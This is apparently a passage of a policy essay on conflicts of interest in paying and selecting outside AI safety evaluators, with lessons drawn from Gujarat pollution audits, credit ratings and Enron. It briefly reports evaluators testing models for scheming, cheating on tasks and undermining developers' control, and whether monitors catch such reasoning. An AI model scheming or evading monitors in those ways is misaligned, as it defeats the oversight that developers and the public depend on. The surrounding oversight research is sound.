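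The best evidence for this idea comes from India, where a similar reform made pollution auditors much more honest in a randomized trial. Congress asked the US securities regulator to consider assigning credit raters in the same way, but the regulator never adopted such a system. American AI laws and pledges still let developers choose their evaluators.

### Why the choice matters even without a fee

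Suppose five honest evaluators would estimate the chance that a new model could help someone build a weapon at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% (invented numbers, averaging 16%). A developer that knows their methods can invite the evaluator likely to say 5%. The public then sees an estimate less than a third of the average, even though nobody has lied and the developer may have paid nothing. If someone else chose the evaluator at random, a single report could still be too high or too low, but reports on many models would not be biased in the developer's favour on average.

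Refusing fees, as METR does, therefore solves only part of the problem. METR doesn't charge OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite it.

Developers have not obviously sought out lenient evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's November 2026 agreements at length but calls the four organizations it selected good picks. He objects more to the questions they will study, since none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

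Apollo Research has explained why a client might leave such questions out. It wants outsiders to examine how a model behaved during training and how the developer responded to warning signs, because evidence of scheming could appear partway through training and disappear before the final version. But Apollo doubts that it can sell these reviews to developers as help with debugging, according to MINT Research. A developer's own engineers are best placed to find the failures they are already looking for, and the developer has the least reason to investigate the cases that need an outsider. If only developers buy evaluations, evaluators may do too little of the work that matters most to everyone else.

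### How a pooled fund would work

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Koivula and Tlaie, who want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund.

Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. As of July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The proposal compares this with the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The levy would grow automatically as companies spent more, and philanthropists could add to it.

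The fund would then decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Candidates would need strong internal security and a record in red-teaming, and would have to use methods from an approved list that the fund could update.

When a model needed testing, the fund would assign a qualified evaluator to it. Koivula and Tlaie don't specify how the fund would choose. It could draw names at random or match evaluators to risks, for example by picking one of several biology specialists. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate, so that nobody works with the same company for too long.

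The fund would pay the evaluator directly, so the developer could not reward a favourable report with a higher fee or more work. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The fund would still need a rule on who sees the results. It could refuse to pay for any assessment without a public summary, which would stop a developer from hiding a bad result.

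An independent nonprofit would run all this, with advice from industry and civil society. This also reduces the risk of breaking competition law, which can apply when rivals pool resources. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene its founding members and provide the initial funding.

Koivula and Tlaie model their plan on TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV. But a boiler explosion destroys its owner's property, whereas most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, so developers have less reason to create such a body voluntarily. They accept that their plan also needs strong liability laws, which would make developers pay for more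 of the harm they cause.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this system over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

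- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual market price.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

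The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile of plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new rules. The reform must therefore have worked partly by changing how existing auditors behaved, not only by bringing in more honest ones.

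The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeated readings all began together. Perhaps the repeated readings would have produced most of the improvement even if plants had kept choosing their auditors. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so comparing the two years hints at its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that someone was checking their work. The result supports the changes as a package, so a fund that assigned evaluators without checking their work could not count on the same success.

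The law also required Gujarat's plants to admit an auditor, and the regulator could punish them for breaking pollution limits, so honest reports gave them a reason to clean up. A fund for AI evaluations might improve reports without changing what developers do, unless regulators, customers or insurers acted on the findings.

The regulator later adopted random assignment, so it has been used outside an experiment. It is much easier to apply to chimneys than to AI models, because many auditors can measure soot and there is a correct value to check their readings against.

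### Why American credit raters still have clients

Congress considered a similar reform for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the agencies' highest ratings for mortgage-backed securities had proved badly wrong. Senator Al Franken proposed a board, made up mostly of investors' representatives, that would assign an agency to give each new security its initial rating. The Senate approved his amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010.

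The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, was weaker. Its section 939F required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, to study the problem for up to two years. The SEC then had to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, using Franken's design unless it found a better alternative.

The SEC staff study, published in December 2012, described the arguments for and against assignment and several alternatives. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. In 2014 the SEC adopted other rules on conflicts of interest within rating agencies, including a separation between rating and sales staff, but it has never adopted an assignment system.

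The SEC did not issue a formal rejection, so its reasons must be partly inferred. Critics of Franken's plan argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement. The system would also have been complicated to run, because the board would have had to judge which agencies were accurate, and a bond can take years to default. Section 939F left the decision to the SEC, so the plan failed when the SEC did not act.

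Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to AI. Accuracy would be even harder to reward, because catastrophes are rare and an evaluator could be wrong for years without anyone noticing. The public might also take an official assessment as proof that a model is safe. The objection about guaranteed work is weaker, because a fund could withhold assignments from evaluators that failed re-checks. Legislators who want such a fund should create it by law and not leave the choice to an agency.

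### What *Frontier AI Auditing* and AVERI recommend

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, gives more detailed rules on independence than on payment. It says that audit firms should not depend materially on any one client and should keep audits separate from consulting. People who lead audits should own no shares in the company they assess, and staff who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period. The paper also recommends standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for an auditor that will accept weaker ones.

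In other fields, a client often counts as material once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers. Unlike FAR.AI's cap, this test applies to each client separately.

The paper lists several alternatives to payment by the developer: insurers, a pool that a regulator administers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or a levy on the industry. It recommends none of them because so little evidence exists, but it calls for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026.

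Insurers get particular attention because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, the policy limit caps an insurer's losses. With a $1 billion limit, a disaster that causes $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion. It would pay for good information about ordinary failures, but perhaps too little for information about the extreme risks that safety organizations exist to study.

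Two people from the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, helped write the paper, as did staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The insurer promotes audits and the evaluators sell them, so they could all benefit from more auditing, though that doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

The AI Underwriting Company has also given money to AVERI, Brundage's institute. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. Some of its donors are non-executive employees of frontier developers. AVERI did not intend to conduct audits when it launched, though it has since tested a Google model.

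Brundage has gone a little further than the paper. When asked how the field should pay for auditing at scale, he suggested pooled industry money, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". MINT Research reports that he was most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on developers' money.

His second suggestion is the simplest reform. It needs someone to choose the evaluator, but no levy or large fund, and it would prevent a developer from picking the evaluator likely to say 5%. Developers could still haggle over fees or pay late, so the body that chooses the evaluator should also set the price.

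### Who chooses and who pays today

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states in requiring audits of AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary, starting in January 2028. Developers still choose and pay their auditors, and a company that must be audited every year may value a lenient auditor more than a company that volunteers for testing does.

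California legislators have considered two bills that would regulate AI auditors but still let companies hire them. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have had some protection in lawsuits. If several bodies were approved, they could have competed for developers' business by being lenient, and the attorney general would have been the main check on them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol on a public register before performing audits that state law requires, and would have given people a way to report misconduct. Companies could use such a register to avoid bad auditors, but they could still choose lenient ones.

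The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 leaves each company to find its own evaluator and does not settle who pays, according to CNBC. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI now cites the accord as one reason for its own programme.

That programme began with promises by the two largest safety-testing clients. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving them the kind of access an employee has. Neither company offered to let anyone else choose the evaluators, and experts told Reuters this was a concern.

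Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. METR's six embedded employees have Anthropic hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

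Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, decides whom to send and gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on those banks. A similar arrangement for AI would follow Brundage's rule.

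OpenAI's agreements of November 16 give it more say over who evaluates it. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive people or cheat. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

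Critics called this a retreat from Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessments' scopes were narrow and said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company can set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

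| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer |
| White House accord | Developer | Left open |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's own funders |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | METR's own funders |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce's own funders, with computing from OpenAI |
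| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | Not public |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Not public |

The evaluators have tried to set common terms themselves. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Two weeks earlier, Apollo Research had published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a framework for testing specific safety claims and reporting the results publicly. Apollo argued in a companion article that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. It also argued that evaluators need the same level of access as an employee.

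Apollo Research is applying this approach at OpenAI. It will test whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, whether tough tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have behaved this way inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work an essential part of the agreement.

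When an evaluator tests a developer's claims, the choice of evaluator matters less, because everyone can see what the evaluator had to establish. But a developer that writes its own claims can leave out the awkward ones. Apollo says every safety case for a frontier model must make four claims about scheming. If all developers had to make the same claims, they would have less control over what evaluators tested, even if they still chose the evaluators.

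### Cost and the shortage of evaluators

A pooled fund would probably have enough money. If five developers each paid $10 million to $50 million a year, it would receive $50 million to $250 million annually. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. Employing 300 of them at $500,000 each would cost $150 million. Even one contribution of $10 million would be more than 12 times what the four charities with itemized tax returns earned from services in 2024.

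The shortage of qualified evaluators would be the harder constraint. If only two organizations can test a model for biological risks, choosing one at random achieves little, because a developer can prepare for both. Developers may make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that measures under discussion to protect trade secrets include barring staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Five developers would then need five qualified teams for each type of risk. A fund should spend some of its early money on training evaluators, or it may only bid up the salaries of existing ones.

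Checking their work would also be harder than in Gujarat, because two teams could get the same data and still disagree about what it meant. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Evaluators would have to settle such rules before testing began. A second team can still catch invented or careless results by rerunning a sample of tests. Rechecking 20% of the work at the same cost per test would raise the bill for testing by a fifth.

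Some safety organizations might also hesitate to take the money. METR would have to decide whether a fee from the fund still counted as compensation from developers. FAR.AI's cap covers charities that act on a developer's behalf, so it probably would not apply to a fund that no developer controlled.

### Capture of the fund

Pooling developers' payments in one fund weakens each company's threat to leave. If five developers contribute equally and one withdraws, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator with one client would lose all its income if that client left. But all five would prefer cheap, quick and lenient assessments, so together they could press the fund to relax its standards.

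Having the Frontier Model Forum convene the fund makes this risk greater, because the Forum holds that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Under a pooled fund, someone else would make those decisions. The Forum could still collect the first contributions, but its members should not control which evaluators qualify or which assignments they get.

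A compulsory levy would remove companies' threat to leave, as long as they could not choose among several funds. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it regulated, and banks could enter or leave its supervision by changing their legal form. Washington Mutual, one of its largest sources of income, collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Rival AI funds could compete for developers in the same way.

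### Developers' consent to access

No fund can test an unreleased model unless the developer gives the fund's evaluator access. Developers are right to be careful, because an outsider could take valuable secrets to a rival. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff would be reasonable in a pooled system if OpenAI could object only on stated grounds, such as a security risk, and the fund decided whether the objection was fair.

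*Frontier AI Auditing* says that if a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. A public statement that OpenAI or Google had turned away the assigned evaluator would embarrass the company, though perhaps less than a report that its model was dangerous.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, may make it easier for a developer to admit an evaluator it didn't choose. In 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave that prevented Google from seeing AVERI's questions and AVERI from copying the model. MINT Research reports that the enclave was expected to add less than 5% to computing costs, with most of the expense in legal agreements and code review. The method is still immature. The test used a small model on a single chip, and AVERI had to trust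 Google's own services to verify part of the set-up. An enclave also cannot replace interviews with staff or a review of how a company makes decisions.

A fund would need legal authority to get that deeper access. Illinois already requires an audit and makes the developer commission it. An amendment could have the state or an independent fund pick the auditor and set the fee, which the developer would pay. It could also limit the grounds on which the developer could object.

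## What credit ratings and financial audits show about paid judgment

Proposals to refuse, cap or redirect developers' money assume that payment can bias an evaluator's judgement. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI evaluators, who are still few and new. But economists have measured it for credit ratings and financial audits, where the party being judged has paid for decades. Bond ratings rose when the companies that issued the bonds began to pay for the ratings. The evidence on audits is mixed, and some suggests that auditors are strictest with their most valuable clients.

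### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, on a scale that runs down from AAA. Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. These companies want high ratings because a higher rating lowers the interest they must pay. S&P made the same change in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while only Moody's charged the issuers.

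Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to test whether payment affects ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

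Ratings rose on average by about 20% of a category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds as well.

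Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) compared ratings with defaults and found that companies with longer relationships with an agency got better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

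Charging investors again would not guarantee neutral ratings. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, while one who has bet against it benefits from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports research in which raters favoured the positions of the investors who paid them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Similarly, a donor to an AI safety organization who believes that AI is extremely dangerous may prefer alarming results. An evaluator that relies on donations instead of fees may therefore replace a bias toward its clients with a bias toward its donors.

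### Whether competition makes ratings worse

Until the late 1990s, Fitch was much smaller than Moody's or S&P. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more of the market, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's market share was small, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were, by one estimate, 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high ("investment-grade") rating. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was large. One possible reason is that competition reduces the future profits an agency expects from a good reputation, which gives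 it less reason to protect that reputation. Issuers may also have shopped around for the best rating.

Becker and Milbourn tested several innocent explanations. Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profitability. Companies' accounts predicted default as well in industries where Fitch was strong as in others, so default had not simply become harder to predict.

Other researchers disagree about the effect. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from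 regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

This matters for AI because almost everyone wants more evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for rapid growth without a loss of quality. More evaluators would ease the shortage of expertise, but as long as developers choose among them, they would also have more chances to find a lenient one.

### Weighing the fee against reputation

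Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, presents a mathematical model of when a credit rating agency would inflate a rating.

In the model, half of all investments are good and never default. The other half are bad and default with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal about which kind an investment is, which is right with probability *e*. It then proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays the fee *F* only if it likes the rating enough to publish it. If the agency has called an investment good despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on, and the agency loses its future profits, worth *R*.

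After a bad signal, the investment really is bad with probability *e*, so it will default with probability *e* × *p*. The agency therefore inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation:

*F* > *e* × *p* × *R*

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 25% chance of default, and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. Inflating the rating then carries a 20% chance of exposure, so the expected loss is $2 million. The agency rates honestly for a fee of $1.5 million and inflates the rating for a fee of $2.5 million. In an economic boom, the chance of default might fall to 10%. The expected loss would then be only $800,000, and the agency would inflate the rating even for $1.5 million.

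The model also predicts that agencies will favour issuers that bring them more business, but it assumes that an agency cares only about money. Many people who work for AI safety organizations could earn more at a developer, so the model probably exaggerates how easily a fee would sway them.

The fee also works differently in AI evaluation. OpenAI's payments don't depend on results, so an unfavorable report puts only future contracts at risk. Suppose an evaluator expects future contracts with a developer to be worth $1 million, and a harsh report would lower its chance of getting them from 90% to 50%. The report would cost it $400,000 on average. If exposure for a false report would destroy a reputation worth $5 million, honesty is the better financial choice only when the chance of exposure is above 8%. If someone independently repeated a random 20% of the evaluator's tests, as in the Gujarat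 experiment, and always caught false results, a false report would cost it $1 million on average, compared with $400,000 for an honest, harsh one.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to a similar change, under which issuers would pay in advance, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from shopping for the best one. Preventing that would require issuers to disclose every rating they requested. Bolton and colleagues also warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into being accurate, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

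AI developers that pay fixed fees have adopted half of this remedy. The other half would be a public list of every outside evaluator that tested a model before release, including those whose results the developer left out of its system card.

### Dependence on one client

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the classic argument about auditors' independence, which comes from the economist Linda DeAngelo. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Competition pushes the first fee below cost, and the auditor recovers the loss from later fees. The auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves early, so the client can threaten to leave.

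The auditor's other clients protect it from this threat, because they may leave if the public learns that it covered up for one client. DeAngelo called their business a "collateral bond" against cheating and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors save much by learning about a client. But an auditor could still fear losing a profitable client, whatever the source of the profit.

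A simplified calculation shows why the client's share of income matters. Suppose a client will leave if it gets an honest report, and all other clients and funders will leave if they discover a dishonest one. If the client supplies 10% of income, the evaluator is choosing between a certain loss of 10% and a possible loss of 90%. An evaluator that cares only about money will be honest if the chance of exposure is above 10/90, or about 11%.

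| Client's share of income | Example | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Upper limit for the largest client of a major audit firm | 0.2% |
| 8% | Average client of one of its local offices | 9% |
| 10% | One developer using all of FAR.AI's cap | 11% |
| 25% | One of four equal clients | 33% |
| 50% | One of two equal clients | 100% |

The examples in the first two rows come from *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000). Reynolds and Francis lacked data on fees, so they measured clients' shares by the clients' sales. They argued that dependence should show up in local offices, which win the clients and sign the reports. A client that provides little of a worldwide firm's revenue can pay for many of the jobs in one office.

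Reynolds and Francis examined 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow in 1996, all clients of the largest accounting firms. Auditors had warned that 224 of them might not survive the next year. Large clients were more likely to receive such a warning, even though an office that depends on them risks losing them by issuing one. Their explanation was that a failed audit of a large company does more damage to the auditor's reputation and leads to more expensive lawsuits.

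Francis sent the paper to the SEC while the agency was considering a ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients, and said he had found no evidence that dependence on fees made auditors lenient. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the firms the ban would have affected. That doesn't make his finding wrong, and Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a later study with the same result.

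### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding losses and debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. Of this, $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for consulting (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

Koivula and Tlaie use the case to argue for their pooled fund. In their account, Andersen saw signs of fraud and "looked the other way" because it did not want to upset a valuable client. At the time, Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times that "if you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client". But he also said that nobody yet had enough information to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen.

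Another problem, according to a 2002 report by a U.S. Senate subcommittee, was that Andersen was judging its own advice. Enron offset losses on its investments using entities called Raptors, which were backed only by Enron's own stock. Andersen had recommended the accounting method for the Raptors but later decided that it broke accounting rules. The correction reduced Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Admitting the mistake earlier would have embarrassed Andersen as well as Enron.

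Andersen had also repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors, but Enron's directors told U.S. Senate investigators that nobody had informed them. A warning that reaches only the managers who caused a problem may do little good. An AI evaluator that reports privately to a developer's safety team could have the same difficulty.

Enron does not fit DeAngelo's theory well. It supplied less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. By the calculation above, even a 1% chance of exposure should have kept Andersen honest. Andersen did suffer the loss, giving up its audits of public companies in 2002 after it was convicted of destroying Enron documents, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. The most likely explanation is that the Houston partners who handled the account had far more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm did. An organization-wide cap such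 as FAR.AI's has the same weakness if one team gets most of its work from one developer.

### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

American companies began disclosing their audit and non-audit fees separately in 2001. Two well-known studies of the new data reached different conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied signs that managers were adjusting their profits. One sign is large discretionary accruals, which are income or costs recorded before any cash changes hands, in amounts that managers have some freedom to estimate. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. This suggests that their auditors were more lenient.

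DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), like Reynolds and Francis, instead studied auditors' warnings that a company might not survive. They found no relation between non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to issue a warning.

Both findings could be right. A warning that a company may not survive is public, and investors may sue an auditor that failed to give one. Outsiders rarely see the many smaller judgements in an audit, such as accepting a generous accrual. Auditors might therefore give way on details but remain firm on the main conclusion. If AI evaluators behave similarly, bias would first appear as softer wording or an easier test, long before anyone called a dangerous model safe.

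But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the accrual result depended on how researchers measured accruals. In a review of auditing research, DeFond and Zhang (2014) found little consistent evidence that non-audit services lower audit quality, although these services can make investors doubt an auditor's independence. Koivula and Tlaie therefore go too far when they write that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives "systematically bias findings". The evidence supports the narrower claim that fees can damage trust in an audit even when researchers cannot show that the fees changed it. METR's main reason for refusing fees is similar.

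### The remedies Congress chose

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Act let companies keep paying their own auditors but restricted what auditors could sell, how long the same people could work for a client, and who inside the company hired the auditors. The SEC later let issuers keep paying credit raters too, after studying alternatives under section 939F.

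**Banned services.** U.S. law (*15 USC 78j1*) bars an audit firm from keeping an audit client's books or providing various other services during the audit. FindLaw counts ten banned categories in the SEC's rules, including designing financial systems, valuing assets and taking over a client's internal audits. An audit firm may still sell these services to companies it does not audit. A similar rule for AI would bar evaluators from selling advice on safeguards, or products such as Apollo's monitor, to the developers they evaluate.

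The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* requires partners to rotate off a client's audit after five or seven consecutive years, depending on their role. For lead partners the limit is five years, down from seven (EY, 2017). The firm can keep the client, so rotation limits personal loyalty but does little to reduce the firm's dependence on the client's fees. Small AI evaluators may have only one person qualified to lead a particular kind of test, so they could more easily adopt another of the Act's measures, review by a second partner. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a similar "four-eyes principle", under which two people must check each decision.

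**Hiring by an audit committee.** The Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing and overseeing the auditor and setting its fee, so managers no longer choose who audits their accounts. SEC rules also require the committee to approve all the auditor's services in advance. A frontier developer could likewise have independent directors hire its evaluators and receive their reports, which would at least make it harder for managers to hide a warning. But Enron had an audit committee before the Act, and it did not prevent the fraud. Directors are also responsible for the company's success and may own its shares.

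The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing public companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. The paper also calls for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits are.

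This proposal may be more valuable than the Act's limits on consulting. In the model above, checking evaluators' work directly raises the chance of exposure, whatever their motive for being lenient. Checking would also catch mistakes by evaluators that take no fees.

### Why bias may be likelier in AI evaluation

These comparisons suggest that an evaluator that depends on fees from one or two developers is more exposed to pressure than a large audit firm, while a charity funded mainly by donors is less exposed. AI evaluation resembles credit rating more than auditing in several ways that make bias more likely.

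Evaluators of frontier AI have fewer than 12 possible clients. The nearest parallel is the market for rating subprime mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Bolton and colleagues cite the SEC's finding that 12 firms arranged about 80% of the deals in its sample.

Adding more developers as clients might not help much. DeAngelo's argument works only if the other clients would leave an auditor they discovered to be dishonest. Listed companies have a reason to leave, because investors might stop believing their accounts. A developer may mind less if its evaluator was too lenient with a rival, and might even welcome it. Donors and governments are more likely to leave, so their money is better protection than fees from another developer.

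AI evaluators also have fewer agreed standards. An auditor that objects to a client's accounts can cite published accounting rules, as Andersen eventually did over the Raptors. An AI evaluator often has only its own judgement about how much risk is too much, so a developer can press for a more favourable interpretation without asking anyone to lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the standards for such work "nascent" and says developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public.

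AI evaluators also face weaker legal liability than auditors. If Reynolds and Francis are right that lawsuits make auditors strict with large clients, AI evaluators lack one of the main reasons for strictness. A victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack would struggle to show that an evaluator's report caused the harm, and a small nonprofit could not pay much in damages. American rating agencies long had similar protection because they argued that their ratings were opinions covered by free speech. This may partly explain why researchers have found clearer signs of bias in ratings than in audits.

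*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. This is difficult to balance because the threat of a large lawsuit could drive small evaluators out of the field, but complete protection would remove a reason to be careful.

A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must find another and report the change publicly, but until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, a frontier developer can usually drop an evaluator without replacing it or telling anyone. Control over access therefore gives a developer more leverage over an evaluator than control over a fee.

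Finally, some mistakes in AI evaluation may never be discovered. When a bond defaults, investors learn that its rating may have been too high. Outsiders can expose a false claim about a public model's safeguards by breaking them, sometimes within days. But they cannot easily check a claim about a model that a company uses only internally, or about a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. Paid evaluators have the most room to be lenient on these questions.

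### Why bias may be less likely

The known fees are small. In one year, Enron paid Andersen about 67 times what the four charities with itemized tax returns could have earned from evaluation and consulting in 2024. But the fees' share of an evaluator's income matters more than their total, so small fees are reassuring only if the evaluator has plenty of other income. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, whereas Palisade got more than 10% of its income from services in 2024, possibly from a single buyer.

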